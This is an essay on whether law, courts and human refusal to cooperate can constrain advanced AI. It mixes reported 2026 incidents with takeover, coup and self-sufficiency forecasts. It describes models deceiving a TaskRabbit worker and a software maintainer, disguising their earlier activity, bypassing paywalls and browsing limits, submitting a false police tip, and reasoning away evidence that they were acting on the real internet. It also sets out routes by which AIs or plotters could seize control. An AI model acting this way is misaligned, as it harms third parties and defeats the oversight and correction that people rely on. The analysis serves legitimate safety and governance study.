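On Friday 12 June 2026, the US government used a legal order to take two of the world's most capable AI models out of service. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that the White House phoned Anthropic at about 1 p.m., called its newest models a threat to national security and demanded that it disable them within about 90 minutes. The formal order, an export control signed by the Commerce Secretary, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone and left its older models on.

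Anthropic thought the order was wrong. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* quotes its view that a narrow way around the models' safeguards did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Fortune (2026) reported that the company also complained that the government had not followed a fair and transparent statutory process. Anthropic still complied, as Salib and Goldstein expect companies to do, and this made the order very easy to carry out. No power engineer or bank clerk had to choose a side, because the company that received the order also ran the models. The shutdown was temporary, since by the end of August Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) referred to customers who used Fable 5.

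Operators have also stopped their own systems without being ordered to. On 20 July, OpenAI found that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down a training service. It then kept one kind of training on its upcoming models paused for two weeks, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes. Anthropic paused some of its training for several weeks after incidents of its own.

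However, an operator can stop only what it notices. In August, Anthropic found that it had missed some records. It went back through them all and discovered that an early version of one model had broken into outside systems in January. A developer also can't switch off copies it does not run. Several companies let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An order like the one in June would not reach those copies.

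In June and July the operators could still shut the systems down. No current AI system holds decisive practical control over anything, so these episodes show only where a conflict would start, not what would happen once an AI had put its own copies and power supply out of the operator's reach.

### How much the systems do alone

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 real freelance projects, such as product animations, architectural drawings and small video games. The median project had taken a professional about eleven hours. Evaluators judged whether an AI agent's version was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

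OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers the tasks that the company's researchers hand to agents. In October, the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that they managed 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the coding for inference, the process of running a finished model for its users.

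Of these tasks, watching a training run is probably the closest to what the AI in the data-centre example does all day. If an agent handles each check correctly 79% of the time and its failures are independent, it has about a 9% chance of getting ten checks in a row right. A second agent might catch some of the mistakes, and many would do no damage, but an operator relying on such an agent would still want a person on call.

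People also still decide what the agents work on. OpenAI wrote in an earlier report, also called *Research acceleration* (September 2026), that people set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. More than half of the tasks that agents successfully completed between January and July, and that would take a person four to eight hours, needed at least one human intervention.

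Neither measure includes physical work. A freelancer could deliver every project in the Remote Labor Index as a computer file, and OpenAI's tasks are also done on computers. Neither measure tests whether an agent could run an organisation for months while people tried to stop it. So the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is strong evidence that AI systems need fewer office workers, but little evidence about their need for people who do physical work, such as electricians. That need may start to change, as Anthropic has begun testing a shared standard for agents that operate physical devices with a first group of laboratories and manufacturers.

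### Hiring people to do the rest

An AI that cannot change a fuse might pay a person to do it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes a test in which GPT-4 got a worker on the errands website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep software out. When the worker asked whether the customer was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight. A human experimenter helped the model with the practical steps. By 2026 agents were hiring people more openly. Luna, the agent that runs the San Francisco shop, hires its staff, and a website called RentAHuman, which opened in February, lets agents book people for errands.

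These are small cases, and the agents did not need legal recognition for any of them. The TaskRabbit worker dealt with an ordinary customer account, and somebody with legal standing has to be behind Luna's contracts. An AI can evidently do a lot using someone else's legal status, as long as that person or company allows it. This makes recognition less valuable to an AI with a cooperative owner than to one whose owner has gone to court.

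Agents have also sought people's help by deceiving them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, gave Mythos 5 a security exercise with internet access. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) recounts how the model invented several identities and tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve a harmful change. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to look innocent. In 9 of the 43 test runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model needed the maintainer's approval and tried to get it without money or any claim to authority.

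### Assets that an AI could lose

Fourie points out that nobody has attributed the unauthorised actions in other recent incidents to any particular agent, whether the company or the developers who set up the tests. Arbel and colleagues argue that, to close this gap, the law must be able to trace each AI's actions to a human and to tell one AI from another so that it can penalise the right one. The second task is difficult because AIs have no bodies and can copy themselves, merge or disappear, and fining one copy of a model achieves nothing if the copy that did the damage has already gone.

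Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Identifiable people would own it, and AIs would run it. Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and the law would treat an action as the A-corp's only if it carried that certificate. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could give other AIs limited permissions, such as permission to order diesel but not to borrow money.

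The proposal depends on what Arbel and colleagues call the resource constraint thesis. Whatever an AI's goals are, it needs money, energy and above all computing power to achieve them. If the A-corp holds these, its manager has a strong reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, because any other AI might spend the resources on something else. A-corps that share control carelessly will tend to go bankrupt. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave as single agents with fairly stable goals. A court could then influence them by awarding damages, even if none of their AIs cared about the law.

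Suppose an A-corp's assets are worth 100 to the AI that manages it, and an illegal act would gain the AI 20. A court that discovered the act would confiscate all the assets, so the act is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 20%. But if the AI has already moved 90 of the 100 to machines that no bailiff, bank or cloud provider can reach, the court can take only 10, and the act is worthwhile even if discovery is certain.

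The law therefore has leverage over such an AI only while the AI needs assets that other people will hand over on a judge's order. During that time A-corps could be very useful, because a court would need cooperation from a bank and a cloud provider but not from the AI. The leverage weakens as the AI acquires its own assets outside the company, and an AI that expected this could behave impeccably until then. An AI manager also has less reason to protect the A-corp's money if the owners can pay out the profits to themselves whenever they like.

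Salib and Goldstein's earlier article proposed rights that would let an AI own property for itself, whereas people would own an A-corp. That makes people more likely to accept A-corps, but it also gives an AI less to lose.

### Restrictions on real websites

The analysis so far covers how the law affects an AI from outside, through the consequences it imposes. An AI might also follow rules because its developers trained it to. Recent evidence on this is mixed.

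Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described four kinds of incident on real websites. Claude models had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link shorteners to get around limits on their own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considered the practical impact minimal and notified each agency. According to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

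One of the forms went to the police. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One page was about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia. The model wrote that it might have information about the case and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. It left the name and contact fields blank, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

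A person who is asked to pay generally understands that the owner wants to be paid. In these incidents, the models treated such a demand as an obstacle to finishing the task. This would be a serious problem in the data-centre example. If the bank cancelled the AI's credentials on a judge's order, an AI of this kind might look for other credentials and miss the legal meaning that everyone else would see in the cancellation.

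Anthropic's evidence from an earlier group of incidents is more informative because its researchers replayed them with changes. The instructions for some security exercises had wrongly stated that the models had no internet access, and the models got into real organisations' systems. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the action, without any threat of punishment, the model went ahead much less often.

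Claude Mythos 5 was harder to stop. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real. Clearer evidence hardly changed its behavior, and it stopped only when the researchers made the evidence unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. In a business simulation, Fable 5 similarly justified fixing prices, although it had previously called the practice unethical.

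A model that reasons like this could know the law and still conclude that a court order was forged, was part of a test, or applied to some other system. A judge would need to address the AI in a way that left no room for such interpretations. Better training may also help. When Anthropic recreated the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But those recreations were simulations in which the rule at stake was the boundary of an exercise, and no model had to decide whether to obey a judge who wanted it switched off.

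### Training a system to follow the law

*Legal alignment* is research on building AI systems that operate according to law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three approaches. The first is to train systems to comply with legal rules. The second is to adapt the methods judges use to interpret rules, so that a system can deal sensibly with situations its instructions don't cover. The third is to use legal concepts as a model for solving problems of trust and delegation. An AI agent acting for a user, for example, resembles an employee acting for a company.

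An AI can comply with the law without being a legal person. Kolt and colleagues suggest that an AI could follow the rules that would apply to it if it were human, whether or not they actually apply. For instance, it would not make fraudulent claims about a product, even though no court could convict it of fraud. Recent statutes in California and New York similarly refer to conduct by an AI that would be a crime if a human committed it. Kolt and colleagues consider the law a minimum standard for good behaviour, to which developers would have to add others.

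Kolt and colleagues prefer law to rules written by AI companies largely because legislatures and courts have public legitimacy. This is a problem when that legitimacy is disputed. They list choices that an AI's designer must make, including which country's law the AI should follow, how it should interpret that law and how reliably it must comply. After a coup, the AI would also have to know which of the country's rival governments' laws to follow. Judges in Rhodesia took more than two years to answer that question, but an AI in the tax office would need an answer immediately.

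The designer's choice could determine how long an AI resists a usurper. An AI that applied whatever rules were effective, as the judge did in *Mangope*, would be working for the usurper within weeks. It might hold out much longer if it required proof that the population accepted the new ruler, as the Fijian judges did in *Prasad*, but it would then have to judge what the population thought, which Fraenkel doubts that even human judges can do.

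### When the officials are machines

In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic describes the character and conduct it hopes to train into its models. Much as Hume and Sharp did, Anthropic observes that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens to cooperate, and that those people could refuse. If AIs did their work, this check might disappear. Anthropic therefore asks Claude to regard itself as one of the "many hands" that such a seizure requires and to refuse to help, even at Anthropic's request, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

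In this passage, legitimacy matters more than legality. Claude is supposed to consider whether someone gaining power is using a fair process, remains accountable, and is acting openly. According to the document, Claude's support for checks and balances need not depend on the law requiring them. This approach might have helped in Seoul, where police shut lawmakers out of the National Assembly because a military decree required it, but the approach also gives a machine a great deal of discretion.

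The game with a hundred officials shows how much could depend on this training. The claimant needs 60 officials to cooperate. Suppose copies of a single AI model replace 50 of the hundred. If the copies all refuse, the claimant cannot win even if all 50 remaining people cooperate. If the copies all cooperate, the claimant needs only 10 of those people. With cooperating copies in 60 posts, it would need no people.

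Copies of one model are also more likely than human officials to all make the same choice. If each of 100 human officials has an independent 30% chance of cooperating, the claimant has practically no chance of getting the 60 needed to win. But if 100 copies of one model have a 30% chance of all cooperating and otherwise all refuse, the claimant wins 30% of the time. A single flaw in the training, or a trick that gets around it, could make the whole civil service cooperate at once. In Seoul, Yoon would have had to persuade Kwak, Cho and the legal officers separately.

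Nobody has tested Claude's refusal in a real seizure of power. The website incidents give some reason for caution, because they involved models doing things that Anthropic did not want. A government that dislikes a supplier's conditions can also look for another supplier. According to Fortune, President Trump ordered federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused the Pentagon's preferred contract terms. The company, rather than its models, refused in that dispute, but a ruler whose AI officials refused orders could also switch suppliers.

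A ruler who gained control of the developer might not need a new supplier. *Claude's Constitution* asks the model to withdraw its help if someone steals it or takes over its training illegitimately, but even then not to resist retraining or shutdown. There is good reason for this, since a model that resisted whenever it judged its overseers illegitimate would be very hard to correct if its judgment were wrong. But it also means that someone could end the refusal by retraining the model, which Yoon could not have done to the officers who stalled in Seoul.

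## Forecasts and scenarios: when human cooperation stops being needed

A ruler who can retrain his officials no longer has to win them over, but he may still need people for other things. An AI that tried to rule a country itself might also need people's help to gain control, keep control, or keep its hardware running. These needs could end years apart and in any order.

### Gaining control, keeping it and staying switched on

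The East India Company won its war for Bengal years before it could collect Bengal's taxes without local officials. An AI that hacked a country's armed drones in one night and disabled the army could be in a similar position. It would have gained control without anybody's help, but it might lose it within months if tax clerks, police and railway workers stayed home.

A takeover could also need people's help only at the start. Suppose a general uses three thousand soldiers to seize the capital and replaces them with robots over the following year. The soldiers could have stopped him on the day of the coup, but a year later they have no way to remove him.

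An AI's ability to keep its hardware running without people is separate from whether it holds decisive practical control. An AI on an island with its own automated mines, chip factory and solar farm might survive even if everyone on Earth died, yet a few warships could destroy it. Ajeya Cotra, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and stay firmly in control while still depending on people for important physical work. Such systems would have decisive practical control, but workers could still cut off their electricity by going on strike.

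### Self-sufficient AI

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) tests for self-sufficiency by asking whether AI systems and their machines could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair power stations and buildings just to avoid shutting down. For a while, they could multiply by making their software efficient enough to fit more copies on the same chips. After that, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power plants.

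If humans died out while they were still maintaining the power stations, even an AI that knew how to do the work might not get enough robots in place before the grid failed. Cotra doesn't expect this dependence to last long, because she thinks AI companies and chip makers will race to automate their own operations. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years once the technology was ready.

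In January 2026 she thought that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Until one exists, AIs that killed everybody would also destroy themselves. This gives an AI that wants to keep running a reason to keep people alive, but not to pay them or obey their courts.

Cotra also expects a period when people still do odd jobs throughout the industry and nobody is sure how hard they would be to replace. That uncertainty could be dangerous because workers might obey a court's order to strike, mistakenly believing that the AIs could not manage without them.

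### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In another post on Planned Obsolescence later in 2026, Cotra proposed three milestones for any field of work, based on what would happen to its output if all the people in it left. In farming today, output would fall to zero because the tractors and harvesters would sit idle.

| Milestone | What would happen if all the people left | When Cotra expects it in AI research |
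|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Output would fall a long way, but not to zero | Within a couple of years, and possibly already |
| Parity | Output would fall by less than if all the AIs left | About two years after adequacy |
| Supremacy | Output would rise | Within a year of parity |

Suppose a laboratory's progress would fall by 60% without its people and by 70% without its AIs. The laboratory has passed parity, but its staff could still severely set back its work by walking out. The two figures add up to more than 100% because people and AIs make each other more productive. Human refusal therefore remains powerful at parity and loses that power only as AI approaches supremacy in the field. AI has already reached supremacy in chess, where a human helper can only slow the computer down.

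Supremacy conflicts with Salib and Goldstein's argument that an AI might hire people even if it did every job better. Their argument from comparative advantage works if dealing with people uses few of the AI's resources. Suppose a technician saves an AI ten hours of chip time, but instructing her, checking her work and producing her food take twelve. The AI is then better off without her, however low her wages are.

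Cotra applies the milestones to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything needed to build and run AI systems, including chips, factories and power plants. She expects AIs that have reached supremacy in research to learn physical skills from far less data than current systems need. Automating production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. Once AI reached supremacy in production, she thinks, every country would rely on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to.

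Adequacy in production is not quite the same as self-sufficiency. Suppose AIs have 100 chips, a fifth of their chips fail every year, and machines can make 5 new ones a year without human help. The stock would shrink towards 25 and stay there. The AIs would survive the loss of all human labour, but their stock would not grow unless they learned to expand the factory.

Other forecasts of automated research fall in roughly the same period. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) extrapolates current growth in computing power and algorithms, and its median date for more than 99% automation is late 2032. METR, which tests AI systems, also employs Cotra. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises its author's estimate of the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Models had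 done better than he expected on large programming jobs whose results are easy to check, though he still found their judgment poor.

These dates are for research, which AIs can do on a computer. The most relevant forecast here is of when AIs will matter more than people both in running the AI industry and in fighting a conflict. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, a summary of the Redwood post, gives a median date of late 2034, more than three years after the same forecast's median for parity in research.

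### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI might become self-sufficient. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee bases this mostly on how slowly robots have spread in the past. Six years before the debate, he watched small robots deliver lunches around a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has since grown, and he knows of no major technical obstacle, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Self-driving cars handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and the remaining 1% took far longer than people had predicted. Lee thinks humanoid robots are further behind, because their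 hands lack a human hand's sense of touch and they break down too often. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years after the first good prototype to produce the hundred million or billion cheap, durable robots needed to replace people.

Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their AI than by their bodies, so better AI could quickly make existing designs useful. Factories already make thousands of humanoids a year, perhaps tens of thousands. Suppose they make 10,000 this year and double their output every year. After ten years they will have built about 10 million. That might be enough if, as Cotra suggests, an AI civilisation of reasonable size needs millions of bodies. The total would not reach Lee's hundred million until the fourteenth year. Durability matters as much as output. In the tenth year the factories would make about 5 million robots, but if each lasted only a week, fewer than 100,000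 would be working at any one time.

It is too early to treat the growth in humanoid robot production as a trend. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* points out that doubling production is much easier from a few hundred units than from half a million, and that most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. But it notes that production is growing faster than it did for many products at a similar stage, even though few manufacturers have invested in highly automated production lines.

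Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AIs on this knowledge by then, since automating chip production is so profitable. If they haven't, a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. She also thinks a very advanced AI might skip humanoid robots and design tiny machines that copy themselves as bacteria do.

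Lee's examples are strong evidence about how fast companies adopt robots when people will do the same work for less, but weaker evidence about an AI whose workers have gone on strike. Such an AI would have reason to pay far more for a robot than a lunch-delivery company would. But a strike would not give robots better hands or teach an AI how to run a chip factory. Lee's 50 years may be too long if people and AIs are already in conflict, but his doubts count heavily against a forecast of ten years.

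### Workers with cameras and earpieces

During the debate, Cotra proposed a milestone that should come earlier. People would still do physical work, but they would not need to know how. They would wear cameras and earpieces, and an AI would tell them where to put their hands. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do. He doubts workers would accept it and hopes they wouldn't.

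Cotra and Lee disagree about how many human workers such a system would need. Cotra asked whether a thousand might be enough, with millions of robots doing the rest. Lee thought the number was more like tens of millions, because the remaining jobs are scattered across the world. If a chip factory needs a mineral from Chile, somebody has to be at the mine there to do the 1% of the work that the machines can't.

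Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. She wants researchers to track this number as it falls, because once it reaches thousands or hundreds, a small group of willing or coerced helpers could be enough for a takeover.

The earpiece would also change whose refusal to work matters. An engineer who alone understands a transformer has great power over an AI that depends on it. But if the AI understands the transformer and needs a person only for the manual work, it can hire someone else. Specialists could therefore lose their leverage a decade before the AI stopped needing people. Once they had lost it, workers could stop the AI only by refusing in large numbers, and they would need some way to coordinate, such as a court order.

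### Ten people who cannot be replaced

In the game with a hundred officials, the claimant still needs 60 to cooperate. Once cooperating machines fill 50 of the posts, any 10 of the remaining 50 people are enough, so the claimant needs a few people but no particular ones.

A legal signal loses much of its effect well before machines fill 60 posts, when the claimant no longer needs any human cooperation. In the original game, an official cooperated only if she thought each colleague had at least a 62% chance of cooperating. With machines in 50 posts, about 21% is enough. To stop the claimant, a court then has to convince officials that each colleague is more than about 79% likely to refuse.

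Suppose instead that the 10 people still needed are specialists whose jobs nobody else can do, and that each independently cooperates with a probability of 0.9. The chance that all 10 cooperate is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

| People the claimant still needs | Each person's chance of cooperating | Claimant's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Any 10 of 50 | 30% | 96% |
| 10 particular specialists | 90% | 35% |
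| 10 particular specialists, after a judgment against the claimant | 70% | 3% |
| Any 10 of 13 specialists | 90% | 97% |

The claimant is far more likely to succeed with fifty mostly hostile people who can stand in for one another than with ten mostly friendly specialists who can't. A court judgment that makes each specialist moderately less willing to cooperate almost eliminates the claimant's chances. This is the strongest argument that law could still matter when an AI has automated nearly everything.

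The specialists' position is also easy to undermine. Training three more raises the claimant's chance of success from 35% to 97%, so a claimant that understood its weakness would do that first. The calculation assumes the specialists decide independently. If all ten always made the same choice, perhaps because they belonged to one loyal unit, the claimant would succeed 90% of the time.

The specialists face different incentives from the officials in the original game. Any one specialist can stop the claimant by refusing, so she doesn't have to worry about being the only one to refuse. She also doesn't have to fear punishment, because only a winner could carry it out and her refusal keeps the claimant from winning. Cooperating is the risky choice, and with the original payoffs she cooperates only if she thinks each of the other nine is at least 97% likely to cooperate too.

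If the claimant has machine soldiers, its threats work again, because the soldiers can punish a person who disobeys whether or not the claimant wins, as a foreign army could in the original game. An AI that has automated its soldiers but not its technicians may therefore be able to force the technicians to work.

### Winning by weight of numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs could defeat humanity without being any smarter than people. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. On his assumptions, if someone creates an AI in 2036 that can do anything a person could do while working remotely, the computers that trained it could then run several hundred million copies for a year. That is more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces, and the copies could earn money to rent more computers.

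People could still switch off the servers, so Karnofsky thinks the AIs would need at least one headquarters safe from shutdown, which they could get by recruiting human allies. The AIs might deceive or blackmail people, or promise to treat them well after taking over. The allies would rent servers and buy land in their own names. Since the headquarters would officially be human property, the authorities might find it very hard to detect or respond to the danger.

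In this scenario, property law protects the AIs before the takeover, even though no court has recognised them as owners. A police officer with no evidence of a crime has no reason to search a warehouse whose tenant pays the rent. Statutes against AI personhood, like those in Idaho and Utah, would not affect property held in a human's name.

The argument is stronger on how AIs would gain control than on what would happen afterward. Several hundred million AIs working remotely could write software, trade shares and design weapons, but they couldn't replace an electrical transformer. Karnofsky expects the AIs to build or take over robots and factories, and the debate between Cotra and Lee is largely about how long that would take. Until then, the AIs could win a war but would still need many of the people they had defeated for physical work.

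### Soldiers who cannot refuse

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a country. If machines that obeyed only the leader replaced soldiers, civil servants and workers, the leader would not have to persuade anybody. Davidson and his colleagues assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and strategy, and robots that can do physical work. They think this is plausible within five to ten years.

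They describe four ways to stage a coup with military machines:

- The designers make the machines obey the head of state even when the orders are illegal.
- An executive at an AI company secretly makes the company's systems loyal to himself, and those systems pass the loyalty on to the military machines they help to design.
- Someone with far better hacking tools than anyone else takes over the machines.
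- A company or an official builds a robot army in secret.

Gaining control would not require a fully automated army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. In the game, the claimant may not need 60 active supporters if enough officials stay at home. Drones could also replace soldiers before robots replaced technicians, because a drone doesn't need the sensitive hands that a technician's work requires. Human help could therefore become unnecessary for gaining control long before the AI industry could run without it.

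Even human soldiers might not do much to stop a coup. In one scenario, nearly everyone in the armed forces relies on the same AI adviser. A few senior officers hack it and make it tell all their colleagues at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Private advice would normally be a poor substitute for the broadcasts that Singh studied, but here each officer knows that the others use the same adviser and can expect them to have heard the same message.

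Law matters most in the earlier stages of these scenarios. A president who is the lawful commander-in-chief has a respectable reason to ask that military systems obey him. In one example, a court allows him to replace civil servants with machines that make only minimal checks on whether his orders are legal. The president uses his legal authority to build a force that later lets him ignore the courts. To make a difference, a judgment has to come while he is still buying the machines.

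The authors recommend that armed forces buy AI from several companies, that no single person be able to command enough machines for a coup, and that developers train systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. They admit that a determined leader might remove some of these safeguards. But they expect many potential plotters to be opportunists, who would try only if they had an easy chance.

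After the coup, strikes would fail if machines could do the strikers' jobs, and the ruler could replace his own supporters too. Weber thought that every ruler had to keep an administrative staff loyal, but this one would have no staff. But Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that if his machines were only pretending to be loyal, they might later take power for themselves. He would then have served them much as the puppet nawab of Bengal served the East India Company.

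### Help without legitimacy

An AI that needs people's help doesn't necessarily need them to think it has a right to rule. It could threaten, pay or deceive them instead, but how well each method works depends on what it needs them to do.

| What the AI needs help with | Threats | Payment | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining control | Blackmail may work on a few key people, but they can still go to the police | The AI needs money that it can spend, usually through an account in a person's name | The lie has to last only until the takeover is complete |
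| Keeping control | Machine soldiers can punish refusal immediately | The AI can hand out seized money, houses and jobs | Officials who deal with the AI every day have many chances to notice |
| Keeping its hardware running | Frightened technicians may work slowly or damage equipment | The AI can pay in food and electricity if it controls the supply | Workers may never learn who is really giving the orders |

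Threats work best for simple tasks that are easy to check. A guard can see whether somebody has loaded a truck, but it is much harder to tell whether an engineer has done her best to find a fault. Cameras and earpieces would help an AI supervise both, but to recognise bad repair work, it would have to know so much about the repair that it would hardly need the engineer's expertise.

The cost of paying people to cooperate depends mostly on how many the AI needs. An AI that needed a thousand people could offer each $1 million a year for a total of $1 billion, which a large company could afford. The same offer to 10 million people would cost $10 trillion a year. This is another reason Cotra's count of the people still needed matters so much. Each member of a small group has more power if the members are hard to replace, but paying the whole group also costs far less.

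Before a takeover, a court can usually interfere with bribes by freezing the account they come from. Afterwards, an AI that controlled the shops and the power supply could pay its workers directly, and legal title to the money would no longer matter to the AI or the workers.

An AI that deceives people into cooperating often relies on the legal recognition of somebody else. A maintenance crew that thinks it is working for a data centre's lawful owner will keep working there, so the AI benefits from the owner's legitimacy. A court can end this deception by publicly announcing that the orders come from an AI that has escaped its owner's control. The crew may keep working for the pay, but the AI can no longer rely on their ignorance.

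Legitimacy is therefore most valuable to an AI that needs skilled work from many people over a long time, and of little use to one that needs a few people for one night. Threats produce poor work, bribing many people for a long time is expensive, and a lie told to millions for years is hard to maintain.

### Keeping the vote and losing the leverage

People might also lose their influence without anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments, markets and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not work without people. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have a reason to educate their citizens and avoid provoking them, whatever the constitution requires.

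Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages and ordinary spending. If its citizens stop working, it soon runs out of money. If AI companies later provide 95% of the revenue, the same strike costs the government at most 5% of its revenue. Automated police could also contain protests without officers who might sympathise with the crowd. Each step may look sensible at the time, because a ministry that automates its work saves money and a country that refuses to automate its army may fall behind a rival.

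Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, whose governments rely on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Courts would still recognise parliament as the lawful authority, and nobody would have broken the law.

Two examples suggest that people can lose economic leverage without losing political power, though neither shows what would happen if a state needed hardly anyone. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil, and it remained one, but it still needed its citizens as soldiers and officials. Retired people in rich countries mostly do no paid work, yet they vote and receive a large share of public spending. However, they live among workers who expect to grow old themselves.

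In this scenario legal rights become more important to people, because they have little else to bargain with. Kulveit and colleagues suggest laws that require human oversight of critical decisions or restrict AI ownership of assets. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AIs own property responds to a different danger, war, which it might prevent, but it would also speed up the shift in wealth that concerns Kulveit and colleagues. Restrictions on ownership would have drawbacks too. Kulveit and colleagues regard them mostly as a way to gain time, and expect companies and countries to look for ways around them.

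### When machines write and enforce the law

Legal recognition could outlast human control of the law. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to take on several legal roles. Their actions will comply with the law or break it, even if no court can hold them liable. They will use contracts and perhaps lawsuits to get things done, and may hire people to act for them where they lack legal standing. They will also write, interpret and enforce the law.

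Some of this has started. In 2023, a Brazilian city passed a law about water meters that ChatGPT had written, and some American federal judges have used AI to research cases and draft opinions. People still had the final say. The city's councillors could have rejected the draft, and they can still repeal the law.

Kolt thinks more capable AI agents could make law hard for people to use. They might change rules faster than anyone could learn them, or justify decisions with reasoning no human could follow. They might also set standards of care that only machines could meet. Many agents would probably run on the same few models, so a bias in one model could affect both the legislature that wrote a rule and the court that interpreted it.

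AIs could also shape the rules that apply to them. Kolt's example is an agent that writes lenient cryptocurrency regulations, or enforces the existing ones weakly, so that AIs can trade online more freely. This would be very useful to an AI that wanted to bribe people without going through a bank. The agent could make the change openly, through a legally valid procedure.

Enforcement could change even more. Police and officials now miss most minor offences and sometimes decline to apply rules they think are wrong. AI agents might detect and punish every violation, which Kolt calls perfect enforcement. He worries that it would end civil disobedience and that people who wanted to challenge a law might be penalised before they could reach a court. A fully automated force would have stalled as human officers did in Seoul only if its designers had trained it to.

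The older theories of law do not rule out a legal system run by machines. Hart thought that a legal system needed officials who shared a standard for deciding what counted as law, and machines trained the same way might share one very reliably. Kelsen required that people generally obey the law, and under perfect enforcement they would. The Fijian test in *Prasad* is harder to meet because it requires willing acceptance, but it would matter only if a court made up of machines chose to apply it.

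Kolt hopes that developers can build agents that treat the law as binding, as Hart's officials do, rather than as a list of penalties to avoid. He considers this an open problem, partly because AI systems tend to find shortcuts that satisfy a test without achieving its purpose. It would also be hard to check whether an agent treats the law this way, since an agent that detected that it was being tested might behave better than usual.

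Suppose a human parliament tries to take back authority by voting to remove AIs from the courts and the police. If the AIs follow the law and step down, people still have control even though they do none of the work. If the AIs instead rule that the vote was invalid, parliament is in the same position as the Privy Council when Ian Smith's government in Rhodesia ignored its ruling. But Smith relied on human jailers who might have changed their minds, and the AIs would not need human cooperation to enforce their decision.
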